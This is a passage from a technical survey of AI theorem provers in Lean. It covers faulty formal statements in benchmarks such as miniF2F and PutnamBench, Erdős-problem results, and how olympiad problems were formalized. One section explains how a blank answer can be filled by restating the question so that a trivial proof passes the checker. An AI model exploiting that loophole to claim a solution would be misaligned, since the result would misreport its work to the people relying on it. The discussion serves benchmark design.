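| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
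| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |

Every prover did worse on the corrected statements, so on balance the defects had raised scores. The corrections made some problems harder and made others provable for the first time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had solved 73 of the 85 test problems that the study classifies as simplified to some degree, but it solved only 56 of them in v2s. It also solved 5 of the 13 problems that had been unprovable. The net loss of 12 problems accounts for nearly all of its 5.3-point drop.

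The five provers ranked in the same order on v2s, but some of the gaps between their scores changed. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B had each solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified test problems. On the v2s versions of those problems, Kimina solved 24 and Goedel 13. Their equal scores on the easier statements had hidden a large difference in ability. On the whole test set, the gap between the two grew from 7.0 points to 10.6.

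These comparisons come from one study, which gave every prover the same statements. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier because the statements may differ. In mid-2025, DeepSeek reported 88.9% on the test set for its largest model, and Cao and colleagues reported 83.6% for their best combination of models, a difference of 13 problems. If both teams used the same statements, the faulty ones affected their scores in much the same way. But Cao and colleagues describe their data as "the Lean 4 version" of miniF2F, and there are several such versions. Some later papers identify the version more precisely. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), for example, specifies the Kimina revision.

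### From an English problem to a Lean proof

At a real olympiad, a system has to read the problem in English, translate it into Lean (called autoformalization when an AI does it), and then prove the result. Earlier work reported about 97% accuracy for the translator Herald on miniF2F and 70.8% for Kimina-Prover. If the two steps succeeded independently at those rates, about 69% of problems would pass both. Ospanov and colleagues combined the steps and compared the proved theorems with the original problems, and only 34.8% of the problems counted as solved.

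A system's score depends on which proofs earn credit. The study's "full score" setting counts any accepted proof, even if the theorem is an excessively simplified form of the problem, while its "Olympiad" setting gives such a proof no credit. On the original test set, Kimina's translator paired with Goedel-Prover-V2-7B scored 77.5% in the full-score setting and 49.2% in the Olympiad setting. On v2s, whose better source statements closed most of this gap, the same pair scored 74.2% and 69.7%.

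The abstract of *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports a larger improvement, from 40% on the original to 70% on v2. In the paper's table, the pair that reached 69.7% on v2 scored 49.2% on the original, so the like-for-like gain is about 20 points. These figures may also overstate how well a fully automatic system would do, because human experts checked that each translation was faithful before passing it to a prover.

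The 97% for Herald came from an automated judge. One language model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another checked whether the result matched the original problem. When Ospanov and colleagues repeated this on the original test set, the judge accepted 97.5% of Herald's translations, while human experts accepted 62.7%. For Kimina's translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

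Part of that gap comes from the way the test works. The translator had 128 attempts at each problem, but the human experts looked only at the first attempt that Lean could compile. With a single attempt per problem, the automated judge was stricter than the humans, passing 49.6% of Herald's translations compared with their 55.3%. The study attributes the gap to the model making more mistaken judgements when it sees many samples. Repetition alone might be enough to explain it, since a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations has about a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 if its errors are independent, and one accepted translation is enough to pass the problem. A large proof search can find a rare loophole in a checker in the same way.

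### Errors across five benchmarks

miniF2F might have been unusually bad because of its age and its many ports. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore looked more widely. They audited 13 released versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, the undergraduate collection ProofNet, the much larger FormalMATH, CombiBench for combinatorics, and DeepSeek's ProverBench.

Defects can be sorted by where they arise. Fidelity issues are errors in the translation to Lean. Evaluation loopholes let a proof count when it shouldn't. Maintenance issues include outdated definitions, competing versions and mistakes in the source. One ProverBench problem has a mistake in its source, so even a perfect translation into Lean would be false. It gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula has x and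 u swapped.

The team wrote 12 checkers that run inside Lean and used them to search about 10,000 statements. One checker tries to prove that the divisor in each division isn't zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Others look for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. The 12 checkers produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers.

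Most of these are warnings, which may not point to an error. The team labelled 55 of the arithmetic warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real issues. A smaller group of 398 findings counts as mechanically certified. ProverBench supplies 208 of them, apparently almost all because its files declare 199 axioms. Some of these axioms are serious errors. Under one of them, every linear function T from pairs of integers to integers has T(1, 0) = 3. The zero function contradicts this, so a prover can use the axiom to prove anything. Other axioms, as Zhu noticed, only restate an earlier part of the same exercise. The totals also count miniF2F seven times, once for each version, so they aren't an error rate.

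In the separate rows, Yang's port of miniF2F had 13 certified issues in November 2023 and has 6 in its current form, while Harmonic's port has none. Each form of miniF2F-v2 has 8, of which 3 are counterexamples. These counterexamples conflict with the claim by Ospanov and colleagues that they have a compiled Lean proof of every statement in v2, because a statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample. Either the two teams examined different copies of the files or one of them is mistaken.

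*FormalMATH* describes two filters on its machine-translated statements. Provers first tried to prove the negation of each one, to weed out false statements, and IMO medallists then reviewed the rest. The audit still certified 141 issues in the 5,560 statements, 55 of them counterexamples. These issues affect at most 2.5% of the statements, but the total number of errors may be higher because the checkers can't detect a true theorem that differs from its source.

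Most of the defects in ProofNet left statements provable but easier than intended. One exercise asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose order is a power of p, and the intended solution shows by a counting argument that p = 13 works. The Lean version required only that p be a natural number. With p = 1 the subgroup contains only the identity, so it is automatically normal. Auguste Poiroux released a corrected collection, ProofNet#, and certified issues fell from 5 to 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers did worse on the repaired statements, as they did on miniF2F-v2. Repairing false statements raises scores instead, as in their test on 20 such statements.

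### When scores approach 100%

PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates in North America. In mid-2025 Cao and colleagues solved 24 of the 644 problems it then had in Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 of 658. A few false statements made no practical difference to these scores because nearly all the problems were still too hard to solve.

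According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 PutnamBench problems by 6 January 2026 and ranked first on the leaderboard. Logical Intelligence says that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 formal statements, proposed corrections and then proved the corrected versions, and that the PutnamBench team verified all this. Without the corrections, no prover could have scored more than 657, or 97.8%. The false statements outnumbered the four problems that Aleph left unsolved, so at the top of the leaderboard the quality of the statements mattered more than the remaining differences between provers. Similarly, the original miniF2F test set contains 13 unprovable statements, which limit the best possible score to 94.7%.

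Even that round of corrections wasn't the end of it. *Maestro* (2026), an October 2026 paper on a prover of the same name, disproved 22 benchmark statements in Lean, two of them in PutnamBench. One is Problem B3 from 2017. It concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and asks for a proof that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean conclusion was:

```
Irrational (f 1/2)
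```

Lean applies f before it divides, so the formal statement is about f(1)/2 instead of f(1/2). The series diverges at x = 1, where Lean gives it the default value 0. Half of 0 is rational, so the claim that the value is irrational is false. Putting parentheses around 1/2 corrects the statement.

The other 20 were in newer collections. Eleven came from NTP4VC, whose statements are conditions to be proved when verifying programs, six from FATE-X, two from arXivLean and one from Lean-IMO-Bench. Most were translation errors, but one of the arXivLean statements was already wrong in the source paper. The maintainers of arXivLean have since removed both of its faulty statements. Strong provers have thus become a practical way to clean up the benchmarks used to test them, at least where statements are false.

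## Formalized open problems and the Erdős cases

miniF2F and PutnamBench consist of problems with known solutions, and a known solution also tests the formal statement. Someone who translates the usual proof into Lean gets stuck where the statement lacks a condition, and if a prover disproves a textbook theorem, the Lean version is almost certainly wrong. Open problems offer neither check. Nobody has a proof to translate, and because nobody knows the answer, a disproof could be a discovery or a sign of a mistake in the statement.

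### The Formal Conjectures collection

*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, a year before the paper. The collection now holds 7,559 statements: 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved research problems, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions. Nearly half come from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on his Erdős Problems website. Another 1,800 come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Lean proofs exist for 98% of the test statements and 42% of the solved research problems.

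The paper sorts misformalizations into three levels, according to where the fault lies:

- **Translation:** the source is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer gets it wrong. In 140 of the 252 fixed errors of this kind, the formalizer misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and in 103 the formalizer overlooked how Lean treats types or operations. Only 9 were slips of syntax.
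- **Underspecified:** the source is accurate but leaves something unsaid (23 errors).
- **Source:** the informal text is not what its author intended (16 errors).

These counts cover only the errors somebody noticed. A Lean expert can often correct a translation error by rereading the source, but seeing that the source itself is wrong takes knowledge of the subject, so errors at the third level may well be undercounted.

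One of Ben Green's open problems illustrates the second level. The problem is whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, some element of A plus some element of B must be composite. An early Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. At N = 1 both sets can be {1}, the only sum is 2, and 2 is prime, so the statement is false. Green's question is implicitly about large N, and the corrected version includes that condition.

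A 1969 paper by Erdős misstated what is now Erdős Problem 918. The chromatic number of a graph is the number of colours needed if no edge may join two vertices of the same colour. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every set of ℵ₁ vertices, with the edges among them, has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Here ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. The 1969 paper left out "at most", so each of those sets had to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. No such graph exists, because if ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, and those vertices have no edges between them and need only one colour. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to an internal draft with this wording.

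The maintainers use such results to revise the collection. Human reviewers check every contribution, and new definitions come with small theorems that test them. AlphaProof then regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect its successes. According to the paper, these inspections mostly reveal misformalizations. Corrections go into the next numbered release, while earlier releases stay unchanged so that scores on them remain comparable.

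Formalizing a problem can also change the informal version, as it did for Erdős Problem 978. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has integer coefficients and doesn't factor into polynomials of lower degree. An integer is m-power-free if it isn't divisible by the m-th power of any prime. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

If k = 3, no prime may divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which happens only finitely often. The statement can also fail for larger degrees. For example, n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8 has degree 5 and doesn't factor, but a product of five consecutive integers is always a multiple of 8, so every value of this polynomial is divisible by 2³ and none is cube-free. After several attempts to formalize the problem, its informal version gained three conditions: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two,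 and no prime p has p^(k−2) dividing every value of f.

### What Aristotle proved about Problem 124

In late November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, had solved Erdős Problem 124 on its own. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run it on a statement from the collection.

The problem concerns numbers whose digits in a given base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on, the sums of distinct powers of 3. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of such numbers, one from each of the bases d₁, …, dᵣ, whenever 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For instance, 20 is 3 + 16 + 1, where 3 is written 10 in base 3, 16 is 100 in base 4, and 1 is 1 in base 7.

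In Lean, the solved version can be written like this:

```
theorem digits_zero_one (r : ℕ) (d : Fin r → ℕ) (hd : ∀ i, 2 ≤ d i)
    (h : 1 ≤ ∑ i, (1 : ℚ) / (d i - 1)) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a : Fin r → ℕ,
      (∀ i, ∀ c ∈ (d i).digits (a i), c ≤ 1) ∧ ∑ i, a i = n
```

Here d lists the bases and a lists the numbers to add. The annotation (1 : ℚ) makes Lean calculate with fractions instead of rounding.

A known result, Brown's criterion, gives a short proof. Suppose an increasing list of positive integers starts with 1, and each later term is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it. Then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, with each term used at most once.

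The criterion applies to the list of all the powers of all the bases, including a 1 for each base. Let x be any term after the 1s. For a base d, let D be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below x add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it, as the criterion requires.

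This argument covers every n, although Erdős asked only about large n. So Alexeev called his Lean statement a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture" in a forum comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

The argument also depends on having 1 in the list. In a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, Erdős asked a harder question, which requires the bases to have no common factor and allows only powers with exponent at least k, for some k ≥ 1. This excludes 1, so Brown's criterion fails at the first term. Terence Tao observed that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made it a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this consequence until Aristotle found the proof.

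### Doubts about the statement and the achievement

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, wanted someone who knew the problem to check the Lean statement, and he wanted a search for earlier solutions, according to Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean Zulip. There seemed to be "some issue" with DeepMind's formal version. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that the statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also works without it.

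Buzzard thought that if both checks succeeded, this would be a very rare event. He ranked solving even a little-studied Erdős problem well above answering a random question from an obscure paper. He also noted that the proof was very short, which he didn't expect of most interesting problems.

Bloom confirmed in the same thread that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. But he considered it about as hard as a competition problem, and thought it might have appeared in a competition and so in the training data. The easy version came from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997, and Bloom doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. He had added it to his website and moved on. He speculated that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the harder question, but found it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention such a simple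 argument.

The mistake in the Lean text mattered much less than the difference between Erdős's own papers. Even a perfect translation of either 1997 version would have produced the easy theorem, so someone had to compare the papers to find the harder question.

### Reconstructing Problem 728

For Problem 728, mathematicians had to work out what Erdős and his coauthors had meant. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. In the collection's first version, a and b had to exceed εn and the gap a + b − n had to exceed C·log n, for given positive constants ε and C. But if b = n, both products equal a!·n!, so the divisibility always holds, and the gap equals a, which can be arbitrarily large.

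*Formal Conjectures* classifies this as a mathematical error in the source, the only one among the 291 fixes. The corrected version considers small ε and adds an upper limit, so the gap must lie between C·log n and C′·log n for any C′ greater than C. The easy solution with b = n then fails for large n, because its gap exceeds εn, which grows much faster than log n.

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof for Erdős Problem #728. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (dated January 2025, evidently a slip for 2026) translates it into ordinary mathematics. The proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy the problem's divisibility condition with a gap between C₁·log n and C₂·log n.

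The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The problem is then to show that one binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k, divides another, the number of ways to choose m from 2m. For a prime p, the exponent of p in the second number equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. A counting argument shows that there is an m for which every relevant prime produces enough carries and none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.

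Requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n would also exclude the easy solutions. The proof satisfies that condition too for large n, because b is exactly half of n and a is only slightly larger. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him which repair he would have chosen, but the proof answers the question under either one.

Sothanaphan describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system, but notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem open but minor, and solvable by known methods. The notes also mention Problem 397, another AI success, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO.

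### Running provers on whole collections

Individual announcements give little information about how many problems a system tried and failed to solve. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026), by Tsoukalas and colleagues, reports results for all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection, of which a system called AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine. In this system, a language model drafts proof outlines and can call AlphaProof to fill the gaps.

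*Formal Conjectures* describes these as nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven, because some problems had several formal statements, and only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. AlphaProof Nexus settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138 that Erdős had also posed. Both problems remain open.

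The remaining case, Problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit may not exist, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities, the largest and smallest values that the share keeps approaching. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version remains open, although Bloom's website marks the problem as solved.

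The headline number could mislead even if all of these proofs were correct, because a collection states each part and variant of a problem as a separate theorem, and these may differ greatly in difficulty.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on 492 conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues had taken from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Google's Gemini had selected 500 conjectures from a pool of 2,649, avoiding famous ones, and an agent based on Gemini had written the Lean statements. Eight were excluded for technical reasons. Adamczewski used the rest without further review and thought it likely that some were wrong.

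He expected few errors because conjectures about integer sequences mostly use elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions. This is a reasonable argument for expecting few wrong definitions, but truncated subtraction and rounded division also occur in elementary statements about integers, as the earlier benchmarks showed.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per attempt. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. With $200 per attempt, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44 of a random 100. Adamczewski rechecked the Opus proofs with Comparator, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that the original checker had run out of resources to verify, so Opus's total fell to 144.

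Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. Nearly half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no outside links or references. Some of the disproofs still look like real discoveries. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun's conjectured upper bound for the terms of a sequence fails at position 550,172. A counterexample at position 0 or 1 would more likely have come from a mistake in the Lean statement.

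FrontierMath Erdős uses a much more carefully selected set of problems. Bloom had criticized using his whole website as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. He chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, from 652 that were open in August 2026. He thought a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection. When it had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most representative one. The other 18 came from an autoformalization system, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. If a problem wasn't well-posed, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The team wrote three conjectures for the question of how many colours the plane needs if points at distance 1 must differ in colour, one for each possible answer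 (5, 6 and 7).

Models could prove either a conjecture or its negation, and Comparator checked the result. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. In additional attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more.

One of those three was a disproof of Erdős's Problem 1. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest element is always at least some fixed positive multiple of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for every ε > 0 there are such sets, with arbitrarily large n, whose largest element is at most ε·2ⁿ. Bloom reinterpreted the proof in terms of lattices and wrote a detailed sketch, which is much stronger evidence than the checker's acceptance alone that Astra answered the intended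 question.

### How wrong statements accumulate among the successes

Even if only a small share of the statements in a collection are wrong, they can make up a large share of the ones a prover solves. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 open statements are wrong, and that a prover solves half of the wrong ones, because they are easy, and 2% of the correct ones. It solves 25 wrong statements and 19 correct ones, so about 57% of its 44 successes are proofs of wrong statements.

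The share of successes that are spurious depends heavily on the prover's success rate. If the prover solved 30% of the correct statements instead, it would have 285 genuine successes and 25 spurious ones, so only about 8% of its successes would be spurious. The spurious share is therefore highest where correct solutions are rarest, which is also where a solution attracts the most attention.

In the audit of 100 statements discussed earlier, three were too weak and four were unprovable. When disproofs count as well as proofs, as in the runs on open problems, the unprovable statements can also become false successes. The audit's sample contained solved problems and supporting statements, so the rate for open conjectures may differ.

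The evidence on the OEIS conjectures is more reassuring. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same 492 conjectures, and Adamczewski reports that human reviewers checked all 44 and found no misformalizations. If the reviewers missed nothing and one treats the 44 as a random sample, the true misformalization rate among such successes could still be as high as about 7%. The review also didn't cover the many additional conjectures that the language models resolved.

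A problem marked "open" may not actually be open. Joseph Myers pointed out in Nguyễn's thread that an "unsolved" problem may have a forgotten solution, follow almost immediately from a known result, or simply have received little attention. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an example of how this affects success rates. Researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures marked as open and reported 13 results. The ratio of 13 to 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

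### When a wrong statement is useful

A proof of a wrong statement is still informative. The easy solutions to Problems 728 and 918 showed exactly which condition was missing, so contributors could add it. According to *Formal Conjectures*, such findings regularly lead Bloom to clarify the informal problems on his website, which also helps people who never use Lean.

Repairs also make later successes more reliable. In the illustration above, suppose the maintainers correct the 25 easy wrong statements after the first run. The same prover would produce far fewer spurious successes on a second run, because most of the remaining wrong statements are hard for it. A stronger prover might expose more of those statements. The improvement depends on people inspecting every success, which the maintainers say they do whenever someone reports a result for an open conjecture.

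Since September 2026, the number of results to inspect has grown quickly. By 29 October, the web page for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved. OpenAI had solved many of these in an October release of more than 700 proofs. In a separate set of 100 open statements from Formal Conjectures, 17 have changed from open to solved. Thirteen of these have formal proofs, one follows from another newly resolved conjecture, and three turned out to be already settled in the literature.

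The collection has also helped people check major announcements. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. A Lean proof confirmed the counterexample using a statement already in the collection. Another Lean proof did the same for his solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization also uses the collection's statement, changing only imports, labels and notation. Using a statement written in advance removes the suspicion that someone adjusted the theorem to fit the proof, but the statement can still contain an error, as happened with Problem 124.

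## Who wrote the formal statements in AI olympiad results

Olympiad organizers keep the problems secret until the contest, so AI teams can't take their formal statements from a collection that other people wrote in advance, as OpenAI could for Navier–Stokes. Someone has to translate each problem into Lean before the prover can start, and any claim to have solved the problem depends on that translation being correct.

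### AlphaProof in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) mentions, in a single sentence, that people translated the problems into formal statements by hand. Two of the company's systems solved four of the six problems that July. AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem. Each problem is worth seven points, and the systems' total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal.

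*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gave the details sixteen months later. DeepMind stopped the main training and froze the system's settings before the problems came out. Experts then wrote Lean statements for the five problems outside geometry. DeepMind had consulted Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, the mathematicians who would judge the results, and they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve problems already in formal language.

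Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. The experts put a `sorry` placeholder where the answer would go, so the formal statement given to AlphaProof didn't include it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers per problem, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

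The difference is probably due to how hard it is to refute a wrong answer. Problem 1 is to find all real numbers with a certain property, so a single number can rule out a wrong answer. Problem 6 is to find the smallest c such that a certain expression never takes more than c different values. Ruling out a c that is too large means proving a smaller bound, which is much of the work of solving the problem. Each of the three proofs took two to three days, during which AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem.

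Lean checked the proofs, and a separate command confirmed that they used only the three standard axioms. Gowers and Myers then marked them under the olympiad's rules and gave them full points. Myers chaired the committee that selected the problems and is a formalizer himself, so he was unusually well placed to notice a Lean statement that differed from the original problem.

AlphaProof used machine-translated problems for training. A version of Gemini turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, which took the equivalent of running one of Google's AI chips for roughly 100,000 days, compared with 80,000 for the main training run. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. In a contest, proving a wrong translation would not solve the original problem.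 Just before the olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems with one attempt each, but only a third of the combinatorics problems in the sample.

### Formal and prose entries in 2025

Two companies reported formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. One was Harmonic, whose prover Aristotle later solved the easy version of Erdős Problem 124. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system may reason informally and run code to find an answer, but outside geometry Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if it has a complete Lean proof without `sorryAx`. Harmonic has published its solutions, so anyone can compare the formal statements with the original problems.

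The other company was ByteDance. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that human experts translated the problems into formal statements during the contest. Problems 3 and 4 needed the system's heaviest search setting, which by default starts from 5,000 conjectures about a problem and can run for days.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results in the same year with proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) contrasts its entry with the previous year's, which relied on formal languages. A prose entry needs no formal statement because the model reads the problem as contestants do. Graders compare the proof with the original question, so a model that misreads the question loses marks. But in a long argument, graders can overlook a gap that a kernel would reject.

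Formal provers did even better on the 12-problem Putnam Competition of December 2025. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that Axiom's AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems in Lean. ByteDance's newer prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 11. Human contestants had a top score of 110 out of 120 and a median of 2.

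In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) present another agent that solved all 12 problems, and note that the perfect scores of AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent are self-reported. LEAP received only the Lean statements and had two attempts. Aristotle solved 9 under the same conditions. LEAP ran for 822 minutes in total, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent.

These comparisons are fair only if all the systems worked from equivalent statements. If a problem asks for a value, a prover has less to do when its statement already contains that value. LEAP also ran after the contest, when solutions were public, whereas DeepMind had frozen AlphaProof before anyone outside the olympiad had seen the problems.

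### When the answer is a blank

Many olympiad problems begin with "determine all" or "find the smallest", which is awkward to express in Lean. Problem 1 of 2024 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. If α = 2m, the sum is m·n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. An odd integer such as 1 fails at n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. In Lean, with a blank for the answer, the problem could look like this:

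```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem floor_sums :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋} = answer := sorry
```

The left side of the equation is the set of all α with the required property, and ∣ means "divides". A contestant's answer would fill the blank like this:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := {α | ∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * k}
```

The solver must then prove that every even integer works and that nothing else does, which is the actual olympiad problem. But a solver can instead copy the left side of the equation into the blank, the same loophole as in miniF2F-v2's competition version. The theorem then states that a set equals itself, and the one-word proof `rfl` is enough. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the statement is true, but an olympiad grader would give the answer no points.

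If the answer is a single whole number, a checker can require digits, which excludes answers such as "the smallest c that works". The form of an answer is harder to restrict when it is a set, function or formula. Suppose the problem is to count the objects of some kind that have size n, and the official answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Most graders would probably accept 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ but reject a sum that adds 1 for every object of size n, although it is also a correct formula. Many answers fall between these two, and Lean has no rule for deciding which ones to accept.

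Axiom acknowledges in *verify_proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking tool, that the tool accepts any definition of the answer for which the theorem holds, without checking the definition's form. Axiom calls the meaning of "closed-form solution" ambiguous and "perhaps a philosophical question that cannot be answered in Lean".

Blanks also make it harder to expose a translation error by proving the negation. With a blank, a disproof in Axiom's tool has to show that no answer works. But if the blank can hold any set, as in `floor_sums`, restating the question as the answer always works, so no disproof exists. A translation error then changes which set is correct.

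The problem "find all real x with 1/x = x" has the solutions 1 and −1 on paper. In Lean, 1/0 = 0, so 0 is also a solution, and a prover can only succeed with an answer equivalent to {−1, 0, 1}. Anyone who compares this with the official answer will see the mistake, but the kernel can't detect it because it isn't given the official answer.

One convention avoids the loophole by writing the answer into the theorem. Kung and colleagues use it in Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts translated and checked by hand, though Maestro later disproved one. The first problem is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)) for all x and y. The Lean theorem already includes the solutions, f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c for any integer c. This gives away little, because anyone who tries linear functions soon finds them, but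 for other problems guessing the answer is a large part of the work.

Another convention requires an answer before the proof begins. AlphaProof's entry worked this way, with Gemini supplying candidate answers. Because Gemini was imitating hand-written examples and trying to find the correct answer, it was unlikely to give an answer that merely restated the question, although Lean would have allowed one. A contest could also compare the submitted answer with the official one before accepting a proof.

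The remaining safeguard is for a person to read each answer, which is quick for an olympiad's six problems but impractical for millions of training problems. For AlphaProof's training problems, DeepMind collected plausible answers and inserted them during translation, so there was no blank answer to exploit.

### Geometry and combinatorics

In geometry, the main difficulty has been stating the problems in Lean. When DeepMind developed AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked much of olympiad geometry, including material on incircles and congruence, and Hubert and colleagues found many of the questions impractical even to state. DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance all used separate geometry solvers with their own languages and rules, so their geometry results depend on those solvers, not on Lean's kernel.

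The choice of formal language affects how hard a problem is. Problem 4 of 2024 asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. Some geometry systems measure angles between lines and ignore multiples of 180°, so the claim becomes that the two angles add up to 0. A contestant who uses ordinary angles may have to handle separate cases depending on which side of a line each point lies, and this convention removes many of them.

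The translator also chooses how to define each point. For example, the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle is also the point where the angle bisectors meet. If the translator defines it by the bisectors, the solver starts with the equal angles but must derive that the circle touches all three sides.

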